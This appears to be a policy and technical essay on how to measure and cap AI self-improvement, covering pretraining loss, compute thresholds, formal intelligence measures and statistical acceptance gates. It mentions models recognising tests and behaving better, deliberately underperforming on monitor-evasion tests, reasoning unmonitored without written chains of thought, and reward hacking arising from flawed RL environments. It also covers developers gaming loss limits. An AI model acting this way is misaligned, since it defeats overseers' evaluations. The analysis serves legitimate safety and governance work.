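GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but differ by more than 15 points on AECI. The three Claude models differ by about 10 points. (Claude 3.6 is the usual nickname for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.) GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a much lower AECI score, so a rule against losses below 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

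Anthropic chose and computed the AECI figures itself, so Epoch AI's public scores are a useful check. They differ by a point or two and give the same order. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4.5 ends at 139.3, and its interval for o3 begins at 143.9, so measurement error is not a plausible explanation for the reversal.

The same thing happened over longer periods. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they were released almost three years apart. On the public index they are 26 points apart. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. Setting a limit on capability requires an estimate of the most a model can do.

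These examples come from 2024 and 2025, when post-training may have been new enough to offer easy gains, and pretraining may matter more again in 2026. Anthropic's recent models only partly fit this view. Losses and scores have improved together overall, but AECI rose by 4.7 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and by 4.8 from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, even though the loss fell by just 0.002 in the first step and by 0.011 in the second. Anthropic's internal model from August has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower AECI (175.8 against 177.4).

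These gaps are serious for a limit on self-improvement. If a system keeps its pretrained model and rewrites only its scaffold, its pretraining loss stays constant however much it improves, so for that system the loss is as uninformative as the measure that assigns 7 to everything. The loss also stays constant if a system improves itself by designing new RL tasks. If a system replaces its base model with a smaller one and makes up the difference with heavier RL, its loss rises, and it appears to be moving away from the limit.

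Loss therefore fails both tests of monotonicity as a measure of the whole system. It isn't order-preserving, because a system with a weaker base model and better post-training could do at least as well on every task as one with a stronger base model. It also isn't certain to improve from one version to the next. OpenAI released o3 two months after GPT-4.5, and o3 had a higher loss.

### Making the number worse on purpose

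A developer required to keep its loss above a limit has a reason to raise the loss, and Kaplan argues that this is easy. 机器之心 describes several ways to do it. Developers could change the usual training schedule, which lowers the loss by shrinking the training steps towards the end of pretraining. They could also add other training objectives, use a method such as text diffusion that doesn't optimise cross-entropy, or let the format of the test data drift from that of the training data. These changes need not weaken the model after RL.

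A crude trick can raise the measured loss without making the model less capable. Suppose the developer makes the raw model assign 10% of its probability, at every step, to a symbol that never occurs, and scales all other probabilities by 0.9. Each token's negative logarithm increases by $-\ln 0.9\approx 0.105$. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then have a measured loss of 0.805, which is worse than GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. The model still ranks every possible next word in the same order, and the developer can remove the symbol after the measurement. An auditor with access to the probabilities would spot this at once, but would find it harder to object to a slightly odd training schedule, because developers have honest reasons to vary the schedule.

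A company can raise its pretraining loss without losing sales, because customers don't pay for low loss. To lower a score like ECI, it must either sell a worse product or misreport its results, and Kaplan thinks auditors are more likely to catch a false report. This argument is weaker for a model the company uses only internally, since it has no customers who would notice a poor test result.

Commenters on the proposal disagreed about how bad the problem is. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a reply to Davidmanheim, expected that developers could easily raise perplexity with only trivial harm to the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim thought pretraining perplexity was harder to manipulate than most plausible measures, unless a developer deliberately sabotages it on a known dataset. Both can be right, because a developer can easily make a model look worse on perplexity than it is, even though making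 it look better is hard.

### Would a limit on loss push developers towards riskier training?

Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers who can't improve pretraining under such a limit will put more effort into RL, perhaps with small base models, or move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage and stop counting it as pretraining. Kaplan considers this the more dangerous route. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments (tasks with automatic rewards), and heavy optimisation can turn a flaw in one reward into a general habit of seeking high scores. Faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

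As evidence, Kaplan reports an automated audit of four models that went through post-training at the same time. 机器之心 gives scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested and might have behaved better for that reason.

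The comparison also doesn't test the claim directly, because it varies the base model while the post-training stays broadly the same. Testing Kaplan's argument requires comparing a weak base model with heavy RL to a strong one with light RL when the two are equally capable after RL, and four models from one batch can't provide that.

Pretraining also carries a risk, because a stronger base model can do more without writing its reasoning down, which makes it harder to monitor. OpenAI found that the set of tasks its models can do without a written chain of thought grows as loss falls, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could. Kaplan acknowledges both findings but replies that the models doing the monitoring also improve with pretraining. Which effect is larger is an open empirical question, but the case against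 loss as a measure doesn't depend on the answer, because loss would not capture the gains from RL even if RL were perfectly safe.

### Kaplan's combined measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three kinds of measurement: a general score after post-training, such as ECI; direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring; and an estimate of how far AI is speeding up AI research, including how much people still take part. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report the share of its research that AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Evaluators working inside the companies would check the numbers. Kaplan also links the plan to a suggestion from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait a set number of days before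 using a new frontier model for AI research, to allow time for testing.

Which models a rule halts depends heavily on how it combines the measures. Suppose a rule sets a floor of 0.88 on the loss and a cap of 145 on AECI. If crossing either limit triggers a halt, the rule stops GPT-4.5 because of its loss and o3 because of its score. If a halt requires crossing both, the rule stops neither model. Halting when either limit is crossed is harder to game, since a developer has to hide progress on every measure. It also halts more harmless models, because each extra measure can raise a false alarm.

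Combining the measures also helps with timing, because loss is available before RL starts, when the developer loses little by stopping, while the general score is available only after the capable model has been built. But each measure keeps its weaknesses. A benchmark index still saturates, and a model that recognises tests may deliberately do badly on a test of whether it can evade monitors. Kaplan gives no thresholds and no formula for weighing the measures, so the plan is more a list of things to watch than a limit.

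### Tokens, bytes and a common text

A limit shared by several companies also requires a measure that is comparable across them. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Splitting a text into more, smaller tokens makes each one easier to predict, which lowers the loss per token.

Suppose two models read the same text. Model A's tokenizer cuts it into 100 tokens, and the average loss is 0.80 nats per token. Model B's tokenizer cuts it into 130 tokens, and the average loss is 0.65. Model A is the better predictor, because its total loss is $100\times 0.80=80$ nats, while B's is $130\times 0.65=84.5$ nats. A therefore gave the whole text a higher probability and would compress it into a smaller file. Yet a floor of 0.70 on average loss per token would require B to stop and allow A to continue.

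The usual fix is to divide the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of bytes in the text. If the text has 400 bytes, A's loss is 0.200 nats per byte and B's is 0.211, which restores the correct order. Davidmanheim notes that OpenAI staff quickly replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that such an adjustment is not hard. The arithmetic is indeed easy. The same fix keeps losses comparable when a developer changes its own tokenizer between versions, which a self-improving system might well do.

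Loss per byte isn't comparable across companies when each measures it on its own code, because a codebase full of repetitive files is easier to predict than a varied one. That is why Kaplan compares only the shapes of the two curves. An outside evaluator could test all companies' raw models on one secret text, but would need access to closely guarded models and would have to keep the text out of all their training data for years. The choice of text would also favour some developers. A model trained mostly on code would do better if the secret text were code than if it were chemistry papers.

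### When the better predictor is wrong more often

Even on a common text, lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses how perplexity trades accuracy against confidence. Imagine questions with two possible answers. One model picks the right answer 95% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.6. Another is right 85% of the time and always gives its choice 0.9. Their losses are

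$$-(0.95\ln 0.6+0.05\ln 0.4)\approx 0.53$$

and

$$-(0.85\ln 0.9+0.15\ln 0.1)\approx 0.43.$$

The second model has lower perplexity, even though it makes three times as many mistakes. The reverse can happen too. If the second model raises its confidence to 0.99 without becoming more accurate, its loss rises to 0.70, and its accuracy would have to reach about 91% to bring the loss back to 0.43. The paper concludes that, in general, a more confident model has lower perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to match.

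The paper also proves a theorem about decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models. If a compact model of this type predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence on which it has very low perplexity but which it predicts incorrectly. Low perplexity on a text therefore doesn't guarantee correct prediction of it. The theorem doesn't establish how common such sequences are in real code, and they may be rare. For someone setting a limit, the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is stronger evidence against using loss as the measure, because it involves models that people have used.

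### Counting operations

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, comes closest to a measure that is both countable and certain never to fall. An auditor can calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed in use, and the running time. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform $10^{15}$ operations per second, running at 40% of full speed, need about 29 days for $10^{26}$ operations. The total compute used to train a system and all its predecessors can only grow, because past operations stay in the count.

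Cumulative compute never decreases over iterations because, like an iteration counter, it is a running total. Also like a counter, it can rank systems in the wrong order, since a failed training run adds to the total and may leave the system worse. Compute is more informative than a counter because models trained with more of it by the same method are usually better, but the method keeps changing as the system improves itself.

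Researchers describe improvements in methods using effective compute, the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to reach the same result. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast methods improve. Epoch AI finds that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of 3, and Amodei guesses 4. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies ECI, estimate about 6.

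| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute under a fixed cap after two years | Cap needed to hold effective compute at its original level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times the original | $1.1\times10^{25}$ |
| 4 times | 16 times | $6.3\times10^{24}$ |
| 6 times | 36 times | $2.8\times10^{24}$ |

The last column assumes an original cap of $10^{26}$ operations. A regulator could write a falling cap into law, but would have to guess in advance how fast it should fall, and the estimates differ by a factor of four after only two years. Over time, a falling cap would also restrict smaller companies and universities.

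A fixed compute cap would still slow progress. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. With a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, effective compute grows thirtyfold a year. A cap would reduce that to sixfold, but a self-improving system would probably raise the efficiency gain by finding better training methods. If AI researchers made two years' worth of efficiency improvements each year, the annual factor would be 36, and a fixed cap would admit almost 1,300 times the original effective compute after two years. Loss at least reflects such improvements in pretraining, and Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who considers it much better than compute for this reason.

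Anthropic's disclosure suggests that existing thresholds are already out of date. Faisal reports that Kaplan and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use that number to define frontier models. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer with no limit on its internal research could stay at the frontier without exceeding $10^{26}$ operations in any training run. Anthropic has called for a threshold of $10^{25}$ since June. That tenfold reduction makes up for about 15 months of progress at a sixfold gain per year, or about 25 months at a threefold gain.

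### Limiting the rate of computing

These figures concern single training runs. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. A regulator could therefore limit the compute a whole company uses each month to improve its models, without limiting capability directly. Stein-Perlman prefers this approach to limits on models. If a rule restricts only which models a company may create, the company keeps discovering better methods. It can then use them all at once when the rule ends, or a thief can steal them and do the same.

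Such a limit needs a definition of the computing that counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026) say in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that cutting the computing that the definition covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel their work to avoid being covered, and that experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. Counting all of a company's work would meet these requirements, but Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition that leaves companies free to use computing for safety research and to offer their models to the public. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress.

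They also treat activities that need little computing as negligible. That is reasonable for today's companies, where large experiments consume most of the budget, but it is less safe for a self-improving system. A better prompt or new control code can improve every later run, even if finding and writing it uses only a tiny fraction of a monthly compute cap.

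## Do formal definitions of intelligence supply the missing measure?

Pretraining loss and training compute are stand-ins for ability, and a self-improving system can gain ability without moving either one. Some theorists have tried to define ability itself, for any system and any task. After surveying definitions from psychology and AI research, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, settled on the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it is

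$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

The agent $\pi$ is any rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment $\mu$ is a computable process that returns an observation and a reward after each action. Chess, an exam or a coin-guessing game can all take this form. Rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $E$ is the infinite set of all such environments. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the weight is about one in a thousand at 10 bits and one in a billion at 30.

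The weights are all positive and sum to at most 1, so $\Upsilon$ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher reward in any environment raises it if no other reward falls. $\Upsilon$ is therefore order-preserving by construction. AIXI gets the highest possible score. It is a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in, and no real computer could run it.

Order-preservation is of little use here, because Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. If two agents behave differently, some environment leads to the first situation where their actions differ and rewards only one agent's action, while another environment leads there and rewards only the other's. The two agents are therefore incomparable, and which one scores higher depends only on the weights. The same result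 rules out getting a measure that never falls between versions by requiring that the system never get worse at any task. If "every task" means every computable environment, only a system that never changes its behaviour can meet that requirement.

$\Upsilon$ also gives specialised systems very low scores. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, a chess computer that performs superbly in one environment of small weight and fails nearly everywhere else. They consider the low score correct for a measure of general intelligence, but it is a drawback when the measure is used to limit self-improvement, and ECI has the same drawback.

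### Estimates that only go up

$K$ is not computable. To find it, a tester would have to run every shorter program and see whether it produces the description. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. A tester can still find a shorter program than the best one so far, which raises that environment's estimated weight. Computed estimates of $\Upsilon$ can therefore approach the true value from below.

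No procedure can approach $\Upsilon$ from above in the same way. If one could, the gap between the upper and lower estimates would shrink to zero. That gap limits the error in every term of the sum, so the tester could work out the exact weight of any environment that gives every agent the maximum reward. Such environments can display any text, so this would amount to computing $K$, which no procedure can do. Tests of real systems mostly give lower estimates because testers can't try every method, whereas the definition of $\Upsilon$ itself rules out upper estimates that converge on the true value.

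### The choice of reference computer

Switching to a different reference computer changes $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. Legg and Hutter see this as some protection, though they acknowledge that the ranking of agents can change. They expect the effect to be minor for highly capable agents if the machine is simple. But the constant appears in the exponent of each weight, so a 20-bit translation program can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

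Leike and Hutter showed how much the choice of weights can distort the scores. For any computable policy, however simple, they construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. They then choose weights that heavily favour this environment. As a simplified case, suppose it gives a total reward of 0.8 to a program that always answers "left" and none to an agent that opens with anything else. If this environment carries 99.9% of the weight, the program scores at least 0.799, and a brilliant system that opens with "right" scores at most 0.001. Every other environment still has a positive weight, so the weighting meets the formal requirements. Weights chosen this way can put AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum and the simple policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and Leike and Hutter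 call the measure "entirely subjective".

They also found a weighting that makes every agent equally good if only a fixed number of steps count. It uses a reference computer that scrambles the agent's actions with every possible key and averages over the keys, so the agent's choices make no difference. On that computer, $\Upsilon$ is a constant, like the measure that assigns 7 to everything.

No regulator would pick these machines, and fixing one sensible machine would at least give a stable scale for comparing versions of one system. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the weighting an explicit part of the definition for this reason, and mentions a symmetric weighting that gives a random agent a score of 1/2. But the meaning of a cap at, say, 0.7 would depend on the machine, and no formula converts scores from one machine to another.

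### What happened when researchers built the test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a working test. They generate programs from random bits, treat each program as an environment, and average the rewards that an agent collects. Each extra bit in a program's length halves the probability of generating it, so simple environments turn up more often and the tester never has to compute $K$.

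Legg and Veness's reference computer runs BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction that writes a random symbol. Rewards run from −100 to +100. The first bit of each program determines whether the sign of its rewards is reversed, so an agent that acts at random averages zero. They discard any program that needs more than 1,000 steps to respond, because the tester can't tell whether it would ever finish. They used the test to score several learning agents. When comparing two versions of an agent, they give both the same sample of programs, which removes some of the random variation from the comparison. They recommend this method for deciding whether to accept a new version, a decision that is made in every round of self-improvement.

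This test is measurable in practice, but it contains few long programs. If each trial's score is the average reward per step, 10,000 random programs give a standard error of at most 1 point in either direction. If ten symbols (the original eight, the random instruction and an end marker) are equally likely at each position, the chance that a program reaches 100 instructions before it ends is 0.9 to the power 100, or about 0.003%. A sample of 10,000 programs would probably contain none that long. The test therefore consists almost entirely of tiny puzzles, and a system could learn to write compilers or design experiments without its score changing.

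Legg and Veness suggest a richer reference computer, perhaps one that simulates three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that the environments it makes likely resemble situations that are likely in the real world. They note that it would be far harder to build. It would also bring back the problem of benchmark design, since somebody would have to decide which real situations to include and how often.

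### Does the world favour simple environments?

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but they object to giving simpler environments more weight. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they point out that people disagree widely about what "simple" means. In their view, simplicity and complexity coexist throughout nature and society, as when individuals form families, firms and nations.

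Legg and Hutter could fairly argue that the weights suit a measure of learning ability because they reward good reasoning. An agent that has seen 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, even though a complicated polynomial fits the same numbers and gives 58. But this doesn't help someone who wants to limit harm, because computer networks, laboratories and financial markets all take long programs to describe, so $\Upsilon$ gives almost no weight to what a system can do in them.

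Even without the preference for simplicity, the weights would have to be unequal, because infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight if the total is to stay finite. Under any such weighting, most environments count for very little.

### Replacing the weights with known ones

There is an obvious way to repair the computability problem. Write down a fixed list of environments, each scored from 0 to 1 in a finite test, and give the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on:

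$$m(A)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}\,V_i(A).$$

The weights are now known exactly. After testing the first 20 environments, a tester knows that the rest can add at most $2^{-20}$ in total, slightly less than one part in a million. In theory, this measure has everything that $\Upsilon$ lacked. It can be computed to any accuracy, has an upper estimate as well as a lower one, and is order-preserving.

The measure $m$ is also nearly useless. Suppose a system goes from complete failure to perfection on every environment after the twentieth. It has acquired infinitely many skills, but $m$ has risen by less than a millionth. If its score on the first environment also drops by 0.00001, $m$ falls overall, because the loss is about five times the gain.

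Weights that shrink more slowly spread the measure over more environments, but more environments must then be tested. If the weights are proportional to $1/i^2$, determining the measure to within 0.01 takes about 61 environments, and to within a millionth about 608,000. In general, if results on $N$ environments always determine a measure to within $\varepsilon$, two systems with the same results on those $N$ can't differ in score by more than $\varepsilon$, whatever else they can do, so the measure is a benchmark with $N$ tasks plus a negligible remainder.

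The order of the list matters as much as the choice of reference computer did for $\Upsilon$. Moving an environment from first place to twenty-first cuts its weight from a half to less than one in two million. A regulator could sensibly put the most worrying tasks first, but the infinite sum would then add nothing useful to the regulator's choice of tasks.

### Self-revision and what is computable

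Other theorists ask which problems a system could solve at all, instead of using averages. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* considers every yes-or-no problem that some program can settle with the help of a resource $A$, such as a database, given unlimited time. It proves that a system which revises itself using only $A$ can never settle a problem outside this class, even if it rewrites the part of itself that makes the revisions. This is because a single program using $A$ can simulate the original system and all its revisions, and so can settle any problem they can.

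This bounds self-improvement no matter how clever the revisions are. For example, no amount of self-revision will produce a general method for telling which programs run forever. If the system gets outside help, such as a teacher's answers, the bound becomes the class of problems solvable with $A$ and the help combined.

As a measure of capability, however, the class behaves like a constant. The theory's example is a system that keeps a growing table of answers it has already worked out. The range of questions it can answer quickly expands without end, while the class stays the same. The class also doesn't rule out a perfect score on any finite benchmark, because a program can store the answers. The paper states that its result puts no quantitative limit on practical improvement, and that limits on the rate of improvement would need an analysis that counts time and other resources.

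### A measure that must fall

*AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) proposes a measure that gives a system a lower value than the system that built it. The values are ordinals, which continue past the counting numbers: after 0, 1, 2 and all the rest comes $\omega$, then $\omega+1$, and so on. A sequence of ordinals can rise forever, but any sequence that keeps falling must end after finitely many steps.

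The measure ranks programs that print programs. A program that prints nothing has rank 0. One that prints only that program has rank 1, and one that prints programs of rank 0, 1, 2 and so on, without stopping, has rank $\omega$. In general, a program has a rank if everything it prints has a rank, and its rank is the smallest ordinal above all of those. An agent's score is the smallest ordinal above the ranks of all the programs that it knows have a rank. Alexander argues that reaching higher ranks takes creativity and pattern recognition, and likens the scale to a ladder that no agent can climb to the top, so the measure would never saturate.

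Suppose a parent agent builds a child, knows the child's code, and knows that everything the child knows is true. The parent can write a program that prints every qualifying program the child would list. Since the parent knows the child is truthful, it knows that this new program qualifies too. The new program's rank equals the child's score, and the parent's score must be higher. Every such child therefore scores below its parent, and a line of these agents must end after finitely many generations.

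Alexander warns against reading this result as a proof that self-improvement stops on its own, since the child may be much faster than the parent and better at solving problems. The measure is therefore misleading as well as uninformative for setting a limit, because it can fall at every step while practical ability grows. A tester also couldn't compute it, since no program can list exactly the programs that qualify.

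The assumptions are also far from how people build AI systems. The one about code is the most plausible, because a system that trains a successor could presumably read the file containing its parameters. But the agents in the theorem know only truths and every logical consequence of what they know, and neither is true of language models. The parent must also know for certain that the child is truthful. In practice a developer, human or artificial, accepts a successor because it passed some tests, and the theorem doesn't cover that kind of trust. It doesn't even cover an exact copy, because an agent that knew its copy was truthful would have to score above itself.

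Two agents working together may also create a child that scores higher than either of them, if each writes half of its code and keeps that half secret from the other, so that neither knows the whole. Alexander speculates that restricting the variety of advanced AI systems might therefore help to control them. The argument assumes so much about the agents that it would be a weak basis for policy.

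### What undecidability forbids

Some writers conclude, mainly from Rice's theorem (1953), that capability can't be certified at all. The theorem covers any property of what programs do, rather than how their code looks, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no program can read the code of an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether that program has it.

No algorithm can correctly judge the capability of every system. A highly capable system can be modified to run another program to completion before starting its own work. The modified system is capable if that program finishes and useless if it runs forever. A perfect capability checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which is impossible.

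In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) applies the theorem to general intelligence, defined relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a scoring rule and a resource budget. Majumdar argues that no program can decide from an agent's code whether the agent meets this definition, and concludes that self-improvement schemes are ill-posed if they rely on a system certifying its own generality or its successor's.

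This conclusion is too strong. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but it allows one that sometimes answers "don't know", as well as proofs about particular systems designed to be provable. The argument is weaker still if the budget gives each task a time limit, because a checker can then run the altered system until the limit and mark it as a failure if it hasn't started work. With finitely many tasks and possible random choices, simulating every case settles the question, though it might take an impractical amount of computing.

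A tester who accepts a small chance of error doesn't need to simulate everything. If the tester draws 10,000 tasks at random from a stated distribution and scores each from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies at most a 5% chance that the sample average falls more than about 0.012 below the true average. A sample average of 0.40 therefore gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.412 on the true average, for the prompts and tools that the tester used. The inequality holds however the system works internally, so the tester doesn't need to read its code.

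The tasks must be new to the system, though. For a system that has adapted to the sampled tasks, Majumdar bounds the expected gap between its average on them and its true average by $\sqrt{2I/n}$, where $n$ is the number of tasks and $I$ measures how much information about them the system has absorbed. With 10,000 tasks and $I=50$ (in natural units), the expected gap could be as large as 0.10. A self-improving system that faces the same test every round can absorb more information each time.

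Majumdar also shows that no finite test can work for every possible distribution of tasks, because a failure might lie in a part that the sample missed. The paper says that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy an agent's claim to generality, but its theorem shows less than this. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks, the proof requires shifting more than 5% of the probability onto tasks that the agent fails. Averages are fairly robust to such changes. Moving 5% of the probability changes an average score by at most 0.05, so an upper limit of 0.412 becomes 0.462. A tester still has to state the distribution, and no theorem supplies the right one.

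### Counting the work

$\Upsilon$ does not depend on how much computing an agent uses. Legg and Hutter left this out deliberately, arguing that a rat with human abilities wouldn't count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. The omission is serious for a limit on self-improvement, because a version that does the same work with a tenth of the computing has the same $\Upsilon$, but its owner can run ten times as many copies on the same hardware.

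*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) defines the least work for a task as the smallest amount of computation with which a system can reach a given standard, using the best input up to a given length. An expert chess player and a novice might both find the right move, but the novice needs far more calculation. A system's "grasp" is the set of standards it can reach at each work budget. One system dominates another in grasp if it can reach every standard the other can with no more work. As with task scores, many pairs of systems are incomparable, for instance when one is better on small budgets and the other on large ones.

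The limit on input length prevents hints from being counted as ability. In one of Sunehag's examples, a program searches for a binary password by trying every possibility in order. If the password has 20 digits and is the last one tried, the search takes 1,048,576 trials. If the program is given the first 10 digits, the search takes at most 1,024. A cap defined by work must therefore also specify how much help the system may get.

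Unlike $\Upsilon$, grasp is computable in principle once the tester fixes the input length and the budget, because every run stops when the budget runs out. But the tester would have to try every input, and there are about $10^{198}$ possible prompts of 100 keyboard characters. One successful run gives an upper bound on the least work a task takes, but to establish a lower bound, the tester must rule out every prompt that might get the task done with less work.

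Sunehag's "reliable work budget" is more practical. It is the smallest budget at which a system succeeds with a required probability, using prompts from a class the tester has chosen. Suppose one system succeeds on 10% of its attempts and another on 40%, each attempt uses the same amount of computing, and the system can recognise a success. To reach 90% reliability, the first needs 22 attempts and the second needs 5. Testers can estimate these success rates by running a single fixed prompt repeatedly. A developer could agree to halt once a system can complete a certain research task with 90% reliability using less than a certain amount of computing. The number has a clear meaning, and it reflects gains in efficiency that $\Upsilon$ does not.

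It covers only one task at a time, so a regulator would need many tasks, and the framework doesn't specify which ones. It also doesn't guarantee steady improvement. Sunehag points out that a change that saves work on one task may add work on another.

The paper also applies its definitions to self-improvement. A system shows "recursive gain" if the successor it helps to build needs less work for the next comparable improvement, or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. Of these formal ideas, this comes closest to the ability that people most want to limit. But measuring it requires deciding which improvements are comparable, which already requires a scale of capability. It can also miss a dangerous acceleration. As Sunehag notes, progress can speed up even while each comparable improvement takes more work, if the amount of work that people and machines can do grows faster. A company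 that doubled its computing power every few months might show no recursive gain and still produce new versions ever more quickly.

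## Can a system be built so that its capability never falls?

None of those formal definitions gives testers a number that they can estimate and that is sure not to fall from one version to the next. Developers can instead choose an ordinary measure, such as the average score on a set of tasks, and add a gate that rejects a proposed change to the system unless there is good evidence that it improves the score. If the gate makes no mistakes, the score of the version in use never falls, so a tester who skips a few versions can't miss an earlier, higher score. The gate doesn't stop the score from rising too far, so developers still need a cap on the score to limit capability.

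### Proofs and complete retests

The strictest gate requires a mathematical proof. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that searches for proofs about its own code. It rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite increases its expected utility, roughly the reward it can expect from then on (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*). The proof must show that switching now is better than continuing with the current code, which includes continuing to search for proofs.

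If a Gödel machine's axioms are true, no rewrite lowers its expected utility. But the axioms have to describe both the machine and its surroundings, and nobody has a usable set for a language model that works with people and software. Utility also isn't the same as ability, so the machine could lose its ability to play chess if chess no longer earned any reward. And testers can't measure expected utility from outside the machine.

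Schmidhuber's PowerPlay (2011) replaces the proof with a complete retest. At each step, the program searches for a new task and a change to its problem solver. It accepts the pair only if the old solver fails the new task and the changed solver solves it and every task accepted earlier. The number of solved tasks can therefore be counted, and it rises by one with each accepted pair.

The count is not very informative, though, because the program invents the tasks. It could add one slightly longer sum at every step, and the count would then measure little more than the number of steps. Skills outside the list can decay without affecting the count. Retesting also takes more computation as the list grows. Building a list of 1,000 tasks takes about 500,000 checks if every change requires a full retest, although the program can skip tasks that don't use the changed part of the solver.

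The success-story algorithm, an older method of Schmidhuber's, undoes changes that haven't been followed by faster long-term reward, according to Ren and colleagues. Because it repairs losses only after they happen, capability can still fall between checkpoints.

### What statistical evidence costs

Language models give varying answers, and a sample of tasks never covers all the tasks that matter, so practical gates have to tolerate some chance of error. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test. They freeze the proposed version, run it and the current version on the same $n$ fresh items, and take the difference in score on each item, which lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a gate that accepts only if the average difference exceeds

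$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}}$$

has at most a probability $\alpha$ of accepting a change that brings no true improvement.

To cover a whole run, the developer divides a total error budget among the tests. With a budget of 5% and 100 tests, each gets $\alpha=0.0005$. The budget has to cover tests of rejected changes as well as accepted ones, because any test can give a wrong result. If the gate accepts one proposal in ten, 100 accepted changes require about 1,000 tests.

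| Tests sharing a 5% budget | Margin with 1,000 items per test | Items per test for a one-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 points | 60,000 |
| 100 | 12.3 points | 152,000 |
| 1,000 | 14.1 points | 198,000 |

The number of items needed grows only logarithmically with the number of tests, but halving the margin to detect smaller improvements takes four times as many items. The measured gain must exceed the margin, so the true gain must be larger still for a change to be accepted reliably. With 1,000 items and 100 tests, a change would need a true gain of about 19 points for Wu and colleagues' formula to guarantee a 90% chance of acceptance, and few single changes to a mature system improve it that much.

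Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the two versions often give opposite results, but successive versions usually agree on most items. Suppose the new version is right and the old one wrong on 3% of items, and the reverse is true on 2%. An exact test that counts only the disagreements has about an even chance of detecting this one-point gain with 5,600 items, while the Hoeffding test needs 152,000. Running 5,600 items is practical for short questions, but not for tasks that each take an agent a day.

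Wu and colleagues tried such a test on an image classifier, with 25,000 random draws per decision. The first proposed change improved accuracy by 11.9 points and passed. The second had gained 0.4 points on the data used to choose it, but in the confirmation test only the new version was right on 401 draws and only the old version on 405, so the gate rejected it. The new version was just 0.04 points more accurate on a separate set of images, so rejecting it sacrificed little accuracy.

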